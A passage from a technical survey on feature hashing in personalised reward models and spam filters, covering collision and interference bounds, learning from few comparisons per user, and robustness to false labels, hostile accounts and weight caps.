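| 2²⁴ | 0.23 | 19% | 1.4% |
| 2²⁶ | 0.11 | 4% | under 0.001% |

A margin of 0.2 reflects a clear preference, because two unrelated vectors of length 1 with 2,048 entries typically have an inner product of about 0.02. Multiplying every user's weights by ten would not help, because it would also multiply the interference by ten.

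For one copy and ε = 0.2, Theorem 7's upper limit on the probability is above 1, so the theorem is uninformative for errors of this size.

By the formula, the error grows with the number of users when m is fixed, so m must grow in proportion to N to keep the error constant. To reduce sign changes to 1% at a margin of 0.2, hashing needs about 271 slots per user, or 117 million for the Yahoo population. That is about 7.6 times fewer than storing 2,048 weights per user separately, but the reward-feature model has only 32 weights per user, and storing those separately would take far less space than hashing.

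### Why the spam filter could still work

With B = 1 for every user, the same formula predicts a great deal of interference in the Yahoo filter at 2²² slots. Yet the personalised filter reduced spam by 30%, and Weinberger and colleagues describe their results as stronger than their theory. This is probably because most users' weight vectors were much shorter than those of the most active users.

Other users' weights affect the variance of the interference only through the sum of their squared lengths. Attenberg and colleagues report that the number of emails labelled per user roughly follows a power law, with a few very active users and many who label almost nothing. Each training step changes the weights by a limited amount, so a user with few labelled emails has short personal weights. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 5% of the 433,167 users have weights of length 1 and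 the rest have weights of length 0.1. The typical interference from both copies is then 0.11, compared with 0.45 if every user's weights had length 1, and a margin of 0.2 changes sign about 4% of the time instead of 33%.

Attenberg and colleagues also mention that emails are redundant. If several words in an email carry the same evidence, their contributions to the true score add up, while the errors partly cancel. Four times as many such words make the score four times as large but the typical interference only twice as large. A reward model may benefit less from this, because subtracting one answer's features from the other's removes any evidence the two share.

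Inactive users have short weights, which reduces interference for everyone. The interference that remains affects these users most, because it is typically the same size for every user while their personal signal is smaller. Attenberg and colleagues found that in small tables, the most active users appeared to benefit at the expense of those with few labels. This pattern disappeared as they added slots.

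A comparison with private vectors shows this transfer between users. Suppose developers split the m slots equally and hash each user's personal weights into a private vector of m/N slots, or about ten in the Yahoo case. Users' weights can no longer interfere with one another, but distortion within each private vector increases. By Lemma 2, the variance of this distortion is about N/m times the squared length of the user's own weights. If all users have weights of length B, the typical distortion is therefore B√(N/m), almost exactly the interference it replaces. For equally active users, pooling the slots therefore does not make the personal part of the score more accurate.

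Pooling matters when users differ. In the illustration above, the shared vector gives everyone a typical error of 0.08 in the personal copy. With private vectors, the error would be 0.32 for the active 5% and 0.03 for everyone else. Sharing lets active users spread their weights over slots that others barely use, but it leaves the others with an error that is large relative to their own weights, which have length 0.1. Developers could avoid this by giving active users longer private vectors, but they would then have to decide how many slots each user gets.

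### What changes when the system trains the slots directly

The first step of the proof requires the sign ξ(j) to be independent of the number in the slot. If the slots are trained directly, this independence fails, because the training data are already hashed with the user's own functions. This matters because a closely related hashing method can fail when its inputs depend on its earlier outputs, as Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*.

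The effect of training on the independence premise follows from the update rule. If all slots start at zero, a training step on comparison t by user v adds

cₜ (H₀(zₜ) + Hᵥ(zₜ))

to the stored vector. Here zₜ is the chosen answer's feature vector minus the rejected one's, and cₜ is the step size times the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. Adding up all the steps gives equation 6 exactly, with w₀ equal to the sum of cₜzₜ over all comparisons and wᵥ equal to the sum over user v's comparisons. Equations 7 and 8 therefore still hold for these implied weights. The difference is that cₜ depends on the margin at the time of the step, and that margin includes the collisions. The implied weights depend on the hash functions, so the average error need no longer be zero.

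This dependence usually helps the user. If a collision lowers the margin on one of the user's comparisons, the model gives the rejected answer a higher probability, cₜ increases, and the step corrects more of the error. This supports Attenberg and colleagues' remark that training tends to avoid large weights on ambiguous slots. They add that training can rely on the rest of the email instead.

The two sums in equation 8 differ in how much training can correct them. The first is the same for every user, so every user's comparisons help correct it. In a model with 2,048 features, every comparison uses the 2,048 slots that contain global weights, while a personal weight in one of those slots matters only to its owner. Hundreds of thousands of users should supply enough data to set these slots close to their best global values. Training would then remove most of the first sum, leaving a typical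 interference of 0.32 and a 27% chance of a sign change at a margin of 0.2. This argument is plausible but does not prove that any particular system behaves this way.

The second sum is harder to correct. It equals ⟨b, z⟩, where b is the vector of errors that collisions add to the user's 2,048 personal weights. The squared length of b averages 2,048 × N/m, so its length is about 14.5, compared with 1 for the user's own weights. The typical error in a margin is only 0.32 because b points in a random direction and little of it lies along z. A user's training steps can correct b only along the difference vectors of that user's own comparisons. Six comparisons span at most six of the 2,048 dimensions, so the correction helps with a new comparison only to the extent that it resembles the old ones. A user with no data gets no correction, and the independence premise holds for that user.

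### What is proved about trained weights

*Sketching Linear Classifiers over Data Streams* (Tai, Sharan and colleagues, 2017) proves a result about linear classifiers trained after hashing. The paper describes the main difficulty as a "cyclical dependency", because the stored numbers and the updates determine each other. Its first theorem avoids following the updates by comparing the weights that minimise a penalised loss on the original data with the slot values that minimise the same loss on the hashed data.

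Put all users' weights into one long vector, let w* be its best value without hashing, and let R be the matrix that hashes it. Tai and colleagues show that the trained slots differ from Rw* by a vector no longer than

γ ε √(8β/λ) ‖w*‖₁.

Here ‖w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, γ is the largest sum of the absolute values of any input's entries, λ is the strength of the penalty, and β can be set to 1 for the logistic loss. The number ε limits how much hashing changes the length of any single feature and the inner product of any two.

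This result gives no useful bound for ordinary feature hashing. If two features share their only slot, their hashed versions have an inner product of +1 or −1 instead of 0, so a single collision makes ε at least 1. Tai and colleagues obtain a small ε by storing each feature in many slots. Even then, the bound suits sparse data. For example, if 433,167 users have weights of length 1, spread evenly over 2,048 features, and the difference vector has the same shape, the bound is about five billion times ε when λ = 1, and larger for a weaker penalty.

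They also prove a version for systems that see each example only once, but it holds only on average over random orderings of the data. They doubt that any such guarantee could hold for the worst orderings, such as one in which all the negative examples come first.

In their experiments, a modified method classified more accurately than feature hashing with the same memory. The modified method stores the largest weights exactly, outside the hashed vector, and hashes only the rest. In a personalised model, this would remove the largest terms from ‖W‖², but the model would also have to store a label for each exact weight.

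### Which collisions training can undo

According to Coleman, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Unified Embedding*, the claim that models learn to cope with collisions during training is partly right. They studied models that predict clicks from categorical features, such as the identity of an advertisement or a website. For each feature value, these models look up a vector in a table with a limited number of rows and multiply it by the feature's weight vector.

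If two advertisements share a row, the model multiplies it by the same weight vector for both. Training changes the row along the same direction for either advertisement, so the model cannot separate them and in effect merges them. If an advertisement shares a row with a website, the two use different weight vectors. When those vectors are orthogonal, multiplying the row by one vector uses only the part of the row that belongs to it. Coleman and colleagues used Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks with 26 categorical features, to test whether training makes the weight vectors orthogonal. They started with all the vectors pointing in the same direction, the worst case, and training turned them towards orthogonality. Their proof covers only single-layer networks, though they expect deeper ones to behave similarly.

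A hashed reward model can't avoid interference this way, because each slot holds a single number that can't be split into one part for Barney and another for Wilma. Training can compensate by adjusting the other slots that a user's comparisons read, but only along the directions those comparisons cover.

Results on MovieLens, where the task is to predict which films a user will rate 3 or higher, confirm that training does not remove all the harm from collisions. Coleman and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. AUC was 88.7% without collisions. With a separate hashed table for each feature, it fell to 85.4% at the largest of three table sizes and 77.1% at the smallest, even though the models trained with the collisions present. Sharing one table of the same total size among all the features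 raised these figures to 87.7% and 82.0%, probably because each feature could then use more rows. These models hash whole vectors, so the size of the loss does not apply to hashed weights.

### From one margin to all margins

Theorem 7 applies to one user and one difference vector, both fixed before anyone picks the hash functions. Even if only 1% of all margins have a large error, the theorem does not rule out that these include every margin for some user.

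As with distortion, a guarantee for K margins at once can divide the permitted probability of failure, δ, by K. This is known as the union bound. Applying Bernstein's inequality once to both copies together, and ignoring its small second term, gives a requirement of

m ≥ 4N ln(2K/δ) / ε²

for weights and difference vectors of length 1. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, one margin requires about 230 million slots. Covering 1,000 comparisons for each of the 433,167 users requires about 1.09 billion. The union bound thus multiplies the number of slots by only 4.8 for 433 million margins, because K appears inside a logarithm. With Chebyshev's inequality, the factor would have been 433 million.

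The total is still too high to be useful, because storing 2,048 weights separately for every user takes 887 million slots and causes no interference. The calculation also keeps the independence premise, so it applies to weights that developers fit before hashing them.

Users keep writing new prompts, so a guarantee for a fixed list of K comparisons does not cover every possible input. A guarantee for every difference vector of length 1 has to cover the one that points in the same direction as the error vector b. On that input, the interference in the personal copy equals the length of b, which is about 14.5 with 2²² slots, or 45 times the typical interference. An ordinary user is unlikely to find such an input by chance, but someone looking for it might. Keeping the length of b below 0.2 would take around 22 billion slots, or 25 for every weight stored.

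Real difference vectors probably don't point in every direction. If they all lay in a 32-dimensional subspace, only the part of b within that subspace would contribute to the error, and the worst error would be about 1.8 instead of 14.5. But developers who knew the subspace could describe each user with 32 weights, and would have little reason to hash them.

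## When each user supplies only a few comparisons

Preference data can be sparse in three ways, each of which affects different bounds: each user may supply few comparisons, there may be few users, or the difference vectors may have few nonzero entries.

Having fewer comparisons per user makes the weights less accurate. The number of comparisons per user, n, does not appear in the bounds on distortion and interference, because both bounds take the weights as given. Less data even reduces interference, because it keeps users' weight vectors short.

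Having few users also reduces interference, which grows with √(N/m), but it makes shared features harder to learn. Barreto and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of the reward-feature model, and it depends on both the number of users and the number of comparisons.

When a difference vector has few nonzero entries, each one is a larger share of the vector. With four equal entries, η is 0.5, more than 800 times the limit that the corrected Theorem 3 sets for 2²² slots. The Chebyshev guarantee doesn't depend on η, so 20,000 slots are still enough. Theorem 7 gets looser, because the largest entry of z appears in its denominator. With 2²² slots and 433,167 users whose weights have length 1, the largest slot value is about 1.7. The theorem then limits the probability of interference above 1 to 2.6% if z has 2,048 equal entries, but only to 54% if z has four. The actual probability is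 about 0.2% in both cases, so sparse vectors weaken the bound here without making interference above 1 more likely.

### A user with no data

If a user has supplied no comparisons, the slots of the tagged copy contain only global weights and other users' weights, so that copy adds only noise to the global margin.

The interference bound is also most reliable for a user who supplied no data. Direct training normally breaks the independence premise of Theorem 7, but it never used this user's tags. The stored vector wₕ is therefore independent of the user's slots and signs under any training method. If the user's prompts and answers don't depend on those slots and signs either, wₕ can replace W in the theorem. The variance of the noise is then exactly ‖wₕ‖²‖z‖²/m, which developers can calculate from the stored numbers without guessing how long each user's weight vector is. If the slots of wₕ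 have a root mean square of 0.1, the typical noise is 0.1 for a difference vector of length 1.

Developers can also avoid this noise by leaving out the tagged copy until a user supplies a first comparison, which takes one bit of storage per user. The Yahoo filter apparently did not do this, since Weinberger and colleagues write that the tagged copy of an email adds only interference when the user has given no feedback.

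### Who gained at Yahoo

Weinberger and colleagues grouped the Yahoo users by how many training emails they had labelled and compared the amount of spam that got through in each group with the global baseline. The personalised filter let through up to 65% less spam for the most active users and almost 20% less for users with no labelled emails. Results for users with one labelled email were identical to results for users with none.

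These gains for inactive users depended on having enough slots, since the small tables that Attenberg and colleagues tested favoured the most active users.

A user with no labels has no personal weights, so the 20% must come from better global weights, and they must have improved enough to outweigh the noise from the tagged copy. Both papers explain that the personal weights in the personalised filter account for individual peculiarities, which leaves the global weights to represent what most people regard as spam.

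In an invented example, nine users each report a newsletter as spam once, and a tenth marks it as legitimate 30 times. A single logistic model fitted to these 39 labels gives the newsletter a 23% probability of being spam and delivers it to everyone. If the model also has personal corrections, with λ = 1 and a negligible penalty on the global weight, the global weight settles at 0.5 and the tenth user's correction at −2.8. The probability of spam is then 62% for a user with no data and 9% for the tenth user, because the 30 legitimate labels have mostly changed the tenth user's correction instead of the global weight.

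In this example, the benefit depends on some users being much more active than others. If all ten users had labelled the newsletter once, the single model would have given a 90% probability of spam. Most people in the PRISM dataset supplied similar amounts of data, so personalising a reward model trained on data like this may help new users less than personalising the Yahoo filter did. Neither paper tested the explanation directly, for instance by scoring emails with only the global weights from the personalised filter.

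### How little a few choices can reveal

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so n choices can distinguish at most 2ⁿ kinds of user. Telling apart Barreto and colleagues' 8,192 synthetic users would take at least 13 choices from each, even with perfectly chosen questions and no mistakes. If a user is unusual in one of 2,048 features, and each feature is equally likely, finding the unusual one takes at least 11 choices. A model may predict many choices correctly before it has identified the user exactly.

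One might hope that a large number of users could make up for how little each one supplies, at least for the shared parameters. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that in one important case it can't. As in PAL, each user has an ideal point, and the score of an answer falls with its squared distance from that point. All users share the measure of distance, a d × d matrix M that determines, for example, how much a difference in formality counts relative to a difference in length. If x and x′ are the feature vectors of two answers and a is the user's ideal point, the margin is

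(x′ᵀMx′ − xᵀMx) + ⟨x − x′, b⟩, where b = 2Ma.

M contains d(d+1)/2 different numbers, and each user adds d more in b. According to their Theorem 3, if each user supplies d comparisons or fewer and the answers are in general position, the data provide no information about M. This is true even with infinitely many users, and even if users report exact margins instead of just choices.

With two features, the reason is easy to see. Let four answers A, B, C and D have the feature vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A user's exact margin for A over B is M₁₁ − b₁, and for A over C it is M₂₂ − b₂. Whatever M₁₁ and M₂₂ are, some b₁ and b₂ produce these margins. A second user brings two more margins but also two more unknowns. Only a third comparison from the same user helps. The margin for A over D is M₁₁ + M₂₂ + 2M₁₂ − b₁ − b₂, and subtracting the first two margins leaves 2M₁₂, which is a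 fact about the shared matrix. (A third comparison between B and C would not help, because its margin follows from the first two.)

With 2,048 features, each user would therefore have to supply at least 2,049 comparisons before anything about M could be learned from the data. The theorem assumes that ideal points can be anywhere. PAL avoids this requirement by restricting each ideal point to a weighted average of a few prototypes, which leaves only a few unknowns per user. Learning the shared part from so few comparisons per user depends on an assumption about how users resemble one another, however many users there are.

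### When low-dimensional structure helps

Learning may also be possible if all the answers being compared lie in a subspace of r dimensions. Wang and colleagues show that each user then behaves as if their ideal point were in the subspace, even if it isn't. With exact margins, r + 1 comparisons from each of r(r+1)/2 users can be enough to find M within the subspace, as long as the answers are varied enough.

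Recovering the whole of M requires repeating this in many subspaces, possibly with different users in each, and combining the results by solving a system of linear equations. If the subspaces are lines, each user has to supply only two comparisons, but each line gives only one number in M, so recovering all of M takes at least d(d+1)/2 lines. That is 55 lines for 10 features and about 2.1 million for 2,048.

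Wang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 10 features and answers on 80 lines. With noisy choices instead of exact margins, two comparisons per user were enough to recover M fairly well when there were many users. Recovery still worked when the answers were only close to the lines, but it can fail as they move further away. These experiments do not show whether answers from a language model fall into suitable subspaces.

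For noisy choices, their bound on the squared error in each subspace is proportional to

√((r² + Nr) / (nN)).

As N grows, the bound levels off at √(r/n), so adding users can't bring it to zero if each supplies a fixed number of comparisons. This doesn't prove that the error itself stops falling, because the bound is only an upper limit. But Wang and colleagues do warn that their estimates may be biased when users supply little data.

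### Low-rank plus sparse parameters

Another approach is to assume structure in the users' weights. A reward-feature model does this, but it cannot represent a taste that its shared features leave out. Pal, Varshney and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Personalization*, add a small correction for such tastes. User u's complete weight vector is

vᵤ = Uaᵤ + bᵤ,

where U is a shared matrix with d rows and r columns, aᵤ contains r numbers, and bᵤ has d entries of which at most k are nonzero. The system stores r + k numbers for each user, plus the positions of the k nonzero entries. With r = 6 and k = 10, that is 16 numbers instead of 2,048.

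Their algorithm repeats three steps. First, it holds U and aᵤ fixed and fits bᵤ by gradient descent, setting small entries to zero after each step. Then it fits aᵤ by least squares. Finally, it uses all users' data to fit U by least squares and makes its columns orthonormal again.

Pal and colleagues prove that this finds the right parameters if each user supplies around max(k, r³) data points and all users together supply around kdr⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. For r = 6, k = 10 and d = 2,048, this comes to 216 data points per user and 27 million in total, or about 120,000 users. For a new user with n data points, they summarise the error as proportional to (r + k)/n, while a separate model for each user would have error proportional to d/n. In this example, (r + k)/n is 128 times smaller than d/n. However, their full bound also contains a term proportional to r³/n, which is larger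 than (r + k)/n here and does not shrink as the number of users grows.

These guarantees do not cover a user with six comparisons, and they rest on conditions that preference data do not meet. They require numerical ratings that depend linearly on the features, features that follow independent normal distributions, and a reasonably good initial estimate of U. Each feature may also appear in only a limited share of users' sparse corrections, because otherwise the algorithm could not tell a common taste from an individual one. A choice between two responses carries less information than a rating, at most one bit. There are about 2⁸⁸ ways to pick 10 features out of 2,048, so finding a user's 10 unusual features from choices alone could take 88 comparisons or more.

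Experiments on real ratings gave better results than expected from these numbers. One used joke ratings from 100 users in the Jester dataset. For 30 of those users, the training data included only a tenth of their 100 ratings. A model with one shared direction and a single sparse weight per user predicted ratings better than either separate models or the shared direction alone. On MovieLens, a model with five sparse weights for each of 241 demographic groups beat separate models with 50 weights each. So the method has worked with about ten ratings per user, but only on models with far fewer features than a typical reward model.

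### Choosing the most informative questions

To choose its questions for a new user, PReF uses a matrix that measures what the user's earlier choices have revealed:

H = Σ σ(M)(1 − σ(M)) zzᵀ + βI.

The sum is over the user's earlier comparisons, M here is the predicted margin for each one, I is the identity matrix, and β is the strength of the penalty on the user's weights. The factor σ(M)(1 − σ(M)) is 0.25 when the margin is zero and 0.045 when it is 3, so a comparison with a predictable answer gives less than a fifth as much information as one with an uncertain answer. The system next asks the user to compare the pair with the largest √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

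Suppose there are two features, β = 1, and the user has answered four open questions that all had z = (1, 0). H then has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another question about the first feature scores 0.71 and a question about the second scores 1, so the system asks about the second. This rule treats all directions as equally important, even if answers to the user's prompts rarely differ along some of them.

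The same matrix also gives a confidence set, a region that contains the user's true weights with high probability. The radius of the tightest version grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, but this version is hard to compute because it requires evaluating H at every candidate set of weights. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore evaluate H only at the current estimate, which multiplies the radius by a factor of order eᵈ. This factor is about 400 for six features and 8 × 10¹³ for 32, which makes the set far too large to give useful information about an individual user's margins. The larger radius does not affect the choice of question, because it multiplies every pair's uncertainty equally. Shenfeld and colleagues suspect that a better analysis could reduce the factor.

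### Tracking uncertainty in a user's weights

A system can also record how uncertain its estimate of a user is and make less confident predictions when the uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* proposes one such method, VRF. A shared encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution over possible tastes. VRF multiplies these distributions together, so more precise ones get more weight and each further comparison reduces the variance. For example, if one comparison suggests a value of 1 with variance 1 and another suggests 0 with variance 4, the combined estimate is 0.8 with variance 0.8.

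VRF then compares the user's distribution with several shared distributions, each with its own scoring function, and gives more weight to the functions whose distributions are closer to the user's. As in LoRe, the user's score is the weighted average of the shared scores. To predict a choice, VRF divides the average margin by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the weighted variance of the shared functions' margins. If two equally weighted functions give margins of 3 and −1, the average is 1 and s² is 4, so the predicted probability falls from 73% to 65%.

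This division never changes the sign of the margin, so it affects a finished model's confidence but not its predicted choices. During training, it reduces the influence of uncertain comparisons. s² also doesn't directly measure a lack of data. A user who is known from thousands of comparisons to care equally about two qualities has the same s² as a user whose weights are evenly split because the system knows little about them. The variance of the user's own distribution affects the weights only if the shared distributions differ in width. If they are all equally wide, this variance adds the same amount to every distance and cancels out.

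On PRISM, VRF predicted about 62% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for a single model. Among new users, its lead over the next best method was largest, at 1.9 percentage points, when it had only one comparison from each. Calibration improved more clearly, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies falling from 8.4 percentage points for the single model to 2.7 for VRF. On Reddit TL;DR, the gap fell from 13.5 to 7.6 points with 100 training comparisons per annotator, but with 150, VRF did slightly worse than the single model, at 12.2 points against 11.6. With little data, tracking uncertainty seems to reduce overconfidence more than it improves accuracy.

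### The pull towards the average

When a user supplies only six comparisons, the bounds on distortion and interference are still useful, but PReF's confidence set and the recovery guarantees for shared metrics and sparse corrections become too loose to use.

The two bounds that still hold compare the hashed score with the score the same weights would give without hashing. They don't cover errors in the weights. Without hashing, for example, the scores for a user with no data have no distortion or interference, but they all reflect other people's tastes.

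For a user with some data, the size of this error depends on the penalty λ. Hold the global weights fixed, and suppose the user's true weights differ from them by D along some direction. If the user answers n open questions along that direction, with difference vectors of length 1, the fitted correction is on average about

D × (n/4) / (n/4 + λ).

With six comparisons, the model recovers 60% of the difference when λ = 1 and 13% when λ = 10. The pull towards the average prevents it from recovering the rest.

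The fitted correction is zero in any direction that the user's comparisons don't cover. With 2,048 weights per user, six random difference vectors cover on average 6/2,048, or about 0.3%, of the squared length of a user's deviation from the global weights. With 32 weights, they cover about 19%. Using fewer weights per user therefore reduces this error far more than extra slots could, provided the shared features capture what the user cares about.

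Lowering λ reduces the pull, but the correction then follows the user's few choices more closely and becomes noisier. If users' deviations along a direction average zero and have variance 1, λ = 1 gives the smallest average squared error. With six comparisons along that direction, this error is about 0.4, compared with 1 if the system ignored the user's data. But for a user whose deviation is 3, the correction falls short by 1.2 on average. The penalty that is best for the population therefore leaves the largest errors for the most unusual users, and someone in a minority may get the majority's answer even without interference.

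## When some users or inputs are adversarial

The bounds on distortion and interference take the users' weights as given and treat the hash functions as random. Hostile users can make the weights wrong by supplying false labels. This increases shared-estimation error, which is the error in a user's score that comes from badly estimated shared parameters, but it leaves both bounds valid. Hostile users can also make their own weights very large, which increases the interference in everyone else's scores. If they know the hash function, they can pick inputs or account names that collide far more often than they would by chance, and the bounds no longer apply.

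### False labels

Spammers can open accounts in a public email system and mark their own emails as legitimate, which trains the filter to let them through. Attenberg and colleagues tested the effect of unreliable labels using the TREC 2007 data, a public collection of 75,419 labelled emails from one server over four months. They replaced the labels of a randomly chosen 20% or 40% of recipients with random ones and compared the results with those for the original labels.

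Random labels made both the global filter and the personalised one worse at any table size, and both needed more slots to get near their best performance. The personalised filter needed more slots than the global one because it stores more weights and therefore has more collisions, but with enough slots it clearly outperformed the global filter.

Attenberg and colleagues point out that random labels are harder to deal with than consistently false ones. If a user always marks spam as legitimate and legitimate email as spam, the user's personal weights can learn to reverse the global prediction for that user alone. Each new label changes the weights less as the labels become predictable, but random labels never do, so they keep changing the weights. Attenberg and colleagues describe the result as background noise in many slots, which makes collisions more harmful.

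Personal weights absorb much less when the false labels come from many accounts. In the earlier newsletter example, one user's 30 "legitimate" labels still left a 62% probability of spam for a user with no data. If the 30 labels instead come from 30 accounts, one label each, that probability falls to about 23%, the same as in a single model without personal weights. Even the nine users who each reported the newsletter as spam then receive it, because their probability is only 36%. A small correction to an account's personal weights is enough to explain its one label, so the 30 accounts look like a majority with ordinary tastes.

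A single persistent account can also do some harm. If one account supplies all the "legitimate" labels and their number rises from 30 to 300, the spam probability for a user with no data falls from 62% to 44%, and the newsletter gets through. The personal correction still absorbs most of the effect, since with a single model the probability would have been 3%.

The TREC experiment did not test accounts that work together. Random labels partly cancel out. If 40% of users label at random and everyone labels equally often, 80% of the labels on an obvious spam email are still correct. If the same 40% all mark it as legitimate, only 60% are correct.

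### Limiting one user's pull on the global weights

In the w₀ + wᵤ design with a squared penalty, a user's data pull on the global weights with strength λ‖wᵤ‖, so the pull keeps growing as the user's correction wᵤ grows. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2022) instead uses the unsquared penalty λ‖wᵤ‖, which limits the pull to at most λ.

Suppose each user's data is a single number, and that nine users have 0 and a tenth has 1,000. The average is 100. With squared loss and λ = 1, Duan and Wang's method puts the shared centre at 0.11, and would keep it there even if the tenth number were a million. The tenth user still gets a personal estimate of 999, because the method never moves a user's estimate more than λ from that user's own data.

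When users have different amounts of data, Duan and Wang recommend weighting each user's average loss by n, the number of data points, and making λ proportional to √(d/n). The largest possible pull is then proportional to √n, so the limit for an account with 300 labels is about 17 times the limit for an account with one.

Let α be the fraction of users whose data are corrupted, in any way whatever, and suppose that the honest users' true weight vectors all lie within a distance D of some common centre. With λ of order √(d/n), the error in every honest user's weights is, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, at most

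√(d/(nN)) + min(D, √(d/n)) + α√(d/n).

The first term is the error that would remain if everyone wanted the same thing and developers pooled all the data. The second is the error added by differences between honest users, and the third is the error added by corruption. Since √(d/n) is roughly the error of a separate model for each user, corrupting 1% of users adds about 1% of that error, ignoring constants.

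Duan and Wang prove this for α below an unspecified constant. They also assume that users' data sets are independent, the loss is convex and has enough curvature near each user's true weights, and the data have no heavy tails. Logistic regression can meet these conditions, so the result covers comparisons with fixed feature vectors.

Its weak point for a reward model is the amount of data it needs. The proof requires n to exceed a constant times d × ln n × ln N. If the constant were 1, a model with 32 weights for each of the 1,287 people in the PRISM experiments would need about 1,700 comparisons per person, far more than their six or so dialogues provide.

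### Corrupted users and shared features

When users share features instead of a centre, corrupted users can distort those features. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, study a model in which each honest user's d weights combine r shared directions, as in LoRe. The directions may differ slightly between users.

Two methods have proven bounds on the corrupted fraction they can tolerate, which depend on the number of shared directions, r. The penalised method fits all users together and penalises differences between their directions. It tolerates a corrupted fraction of up to a small constant times r^(−3/2). The spectral method fits each user separately, shortens the longest weight vectors, and finds the shared directions by singular value decomposition. It tolerates up to a small constant times 1/r. For six shared directions, r^(−3/2) is 6.8% and 1/r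 is 17%. For 32, they are 0.6% and 3.1%. The actual limits are lower, because these values are multiplied by small constants that are not specified.

The reason for the limit is clearest in the spectral method. The proof requires honest users' weights to cover all r directions, but the weakest direction may account for only about 1/r of their average squared length. If corrupted users make up much more than 1/r of the population, a false direction can outweigh a true one, and the decomposition may keep the false one. The tolerated fraction also depends on how much honest users' weight vectors vary in length. If the longest is three times the root mean square length, the spectral method tolerates only a ninth as many corrupted users as it would if all the lengths were equal.

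Tolerating more corrupted users increases the error for honest users. In the simplest case, where honest users' weight vectors have lengths of around 1, corruption adds an error of about αr^(3/2)√(d/n) with the penalised method and √(αr) with the spectral one. More data per user reduces only the first of these. Both methods include a final step that keeps the error at around √(d/n) or less, so an honest user should do about as well as with a separate model.

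Both bounds assume that the features have light tails and vary in every direction, and that each user provides at least a constant times d + ln N data points. With 2,048 original features, that probably means thousands of comparisons per user. The penalised method can work with about r + ln N data points per user, but then it loses the guarantee that users do no worse than with separate models. Tian, Gu and Feng extend their results from linear regression to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, but not to features that a neural network learns from the comparisons.

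### What newer methods add

No method can have a corruption error below about α/√n. This is smaller than Duan and Wang's α√(d/n) by a factor of √d, which is 5.7 for 32 weights and 45 for 2,048. In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) study a simple case in which every user's data are normally distributed around the true vector. They show that a wide range of penalties that pull users towards a shared centre, both squared and unsquared, have a worst-case error of order α√(d/n), so the gap is not just a weakness in Duan and Wang's proof.

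Scoring each user for suspicion and excluding those with the highest scores does not remove the gap either. An honest user's estimate has a small error in each of d directions, and together these errors put it about √(d/n) from the truth. A corrupted estimate at the same distance therefore looks normal. Only comparing users with each other reveals the difference, because honest errors point in different directions while corrupted ones may all point the same way.

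The 2026 paper proposes a filtering method that uses this difference. It estimates how much honest users' gradients should vary and removes the influence of any gradients that produce too much variation in some direction. Its error is within logarithmic factors of the best possible over a broad range of conditions. The proof again requires light-tailed gradients and enough curvature near the true weights.

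These results cover learning many related tasks in general, not preferences between answers specifically. Even in the general setting, *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (2025) describes robustness to corrupted tasks that break the shared structure as "less explored". For a reward model with a few comparisons per user, none of the bounds above gives a usable limit on how many accounts may be hostile.

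### One user with very large weights

A user with very large weights harms others in a hashed reward model even if the global weights are perfect. The interference bound sums the squared lengths of all users' weight vectors, so a user whose vector has length L adds L²/m to the variance of every other user's personal copy, where m is the number of slots and the difference vector has length 1. With 433,167 users whose weights have length 1, one more user with weights of length 658 doubles the variance. At 2²² slots, the typical interference from both copies rises from 0.45 to 0.64.

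The harm also depends on how the user's weights are distributed over the features. If a weight vector of length 658 is spread over 2,048 features, everyone's scores become somewhat noisier. Putting all the weight in one feature leaves most users unaffected, but about one in 2,048 has a personal weight in the affected slot, and that user's margin is off by about 14.5 for a difference vector with equal entries. The variance is the same in both cases, which is why Theorem 7 also includes the largest slot value.

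The squared penalty already limits the length of a user's weights, wᵤ. The fitted weights can't give a higher sum of loss and penalty than wᵤ = 0 would, so (λ/2)‖wᵤ‖² is at most the loss of the global weights on that user's comparisons. If the global margins are zero and λ = 1, then ‖wᵤ‖ is at most √(1.39n) for a user with n comparisons, which is 2.9 for six comparisons and 118 for 10,000. Because the limit grows with n, it is of little use against an account that submits comparisons automatically.

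### What a cap on each user's weights restores

Developers can instead set a fixed cap, B, on the length of each user's weights. Without hashing, they can shorten any user's vector that exceeds B. Hashing mixes the users' weights together in one vector, so there is no separate vector to shorten. But if all slots start at zero, user v's implied weights are the sum of that user's training steps, cₜzₜ, so their length cannot exceed the sum of cₜ‖zₜ‖. The system could keep this sum for each user and stop training on the user's comparisons once it reaches B. Storing the sums at four bytes per user would add 1.7 megabytes to the 17 megabytes that 2²² slots take up.

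This cap is stricter than necessary because steps in opposite directions cancel in the weights but still add to the sum. It also requires the system to count repeated passes over the same comparison.

Whatever labels the users supply, the typical interference from both copies is then at most B√(2N/m), as long as the weights do not depend on the slots and signs of the user being scored. This is the earlier figure for users whose weights all have length B. The actual interference can be much lower. In the earlier illustration, where only 5% of users had weights of length 1, it was 0.11 instead of 0.45. It rises to 0.12 if 1% of users turn hostile and push their weights up to the cap, and to 0.18 if 10% do. Without a cap, one account could cause more interference than that.

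The cap does not limit the number of accounts. A million extra accounts with weights at the cap would raise the typical interference in this illustration to 0.70. To keep the bound useful, developers have to limit how many accounts one person can open, or give new accounts a smaller cap.

A low cap also affects honest users with strong tastes. Barney's personal weight of −3.0 outweighed a global weight of 2.0 for the word "viagra". With a cap of 1, the filter would keep blocking emails he wants.

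### Inputs that depend on the hash function

Hashing helps against some adversarial inputs. Weinberger and colleagues note that spammers deliberately misspell words, because a filter with a limited dictionary leaves out rare words. A hashed filter maps every misspelling to a slot and can learn from it.

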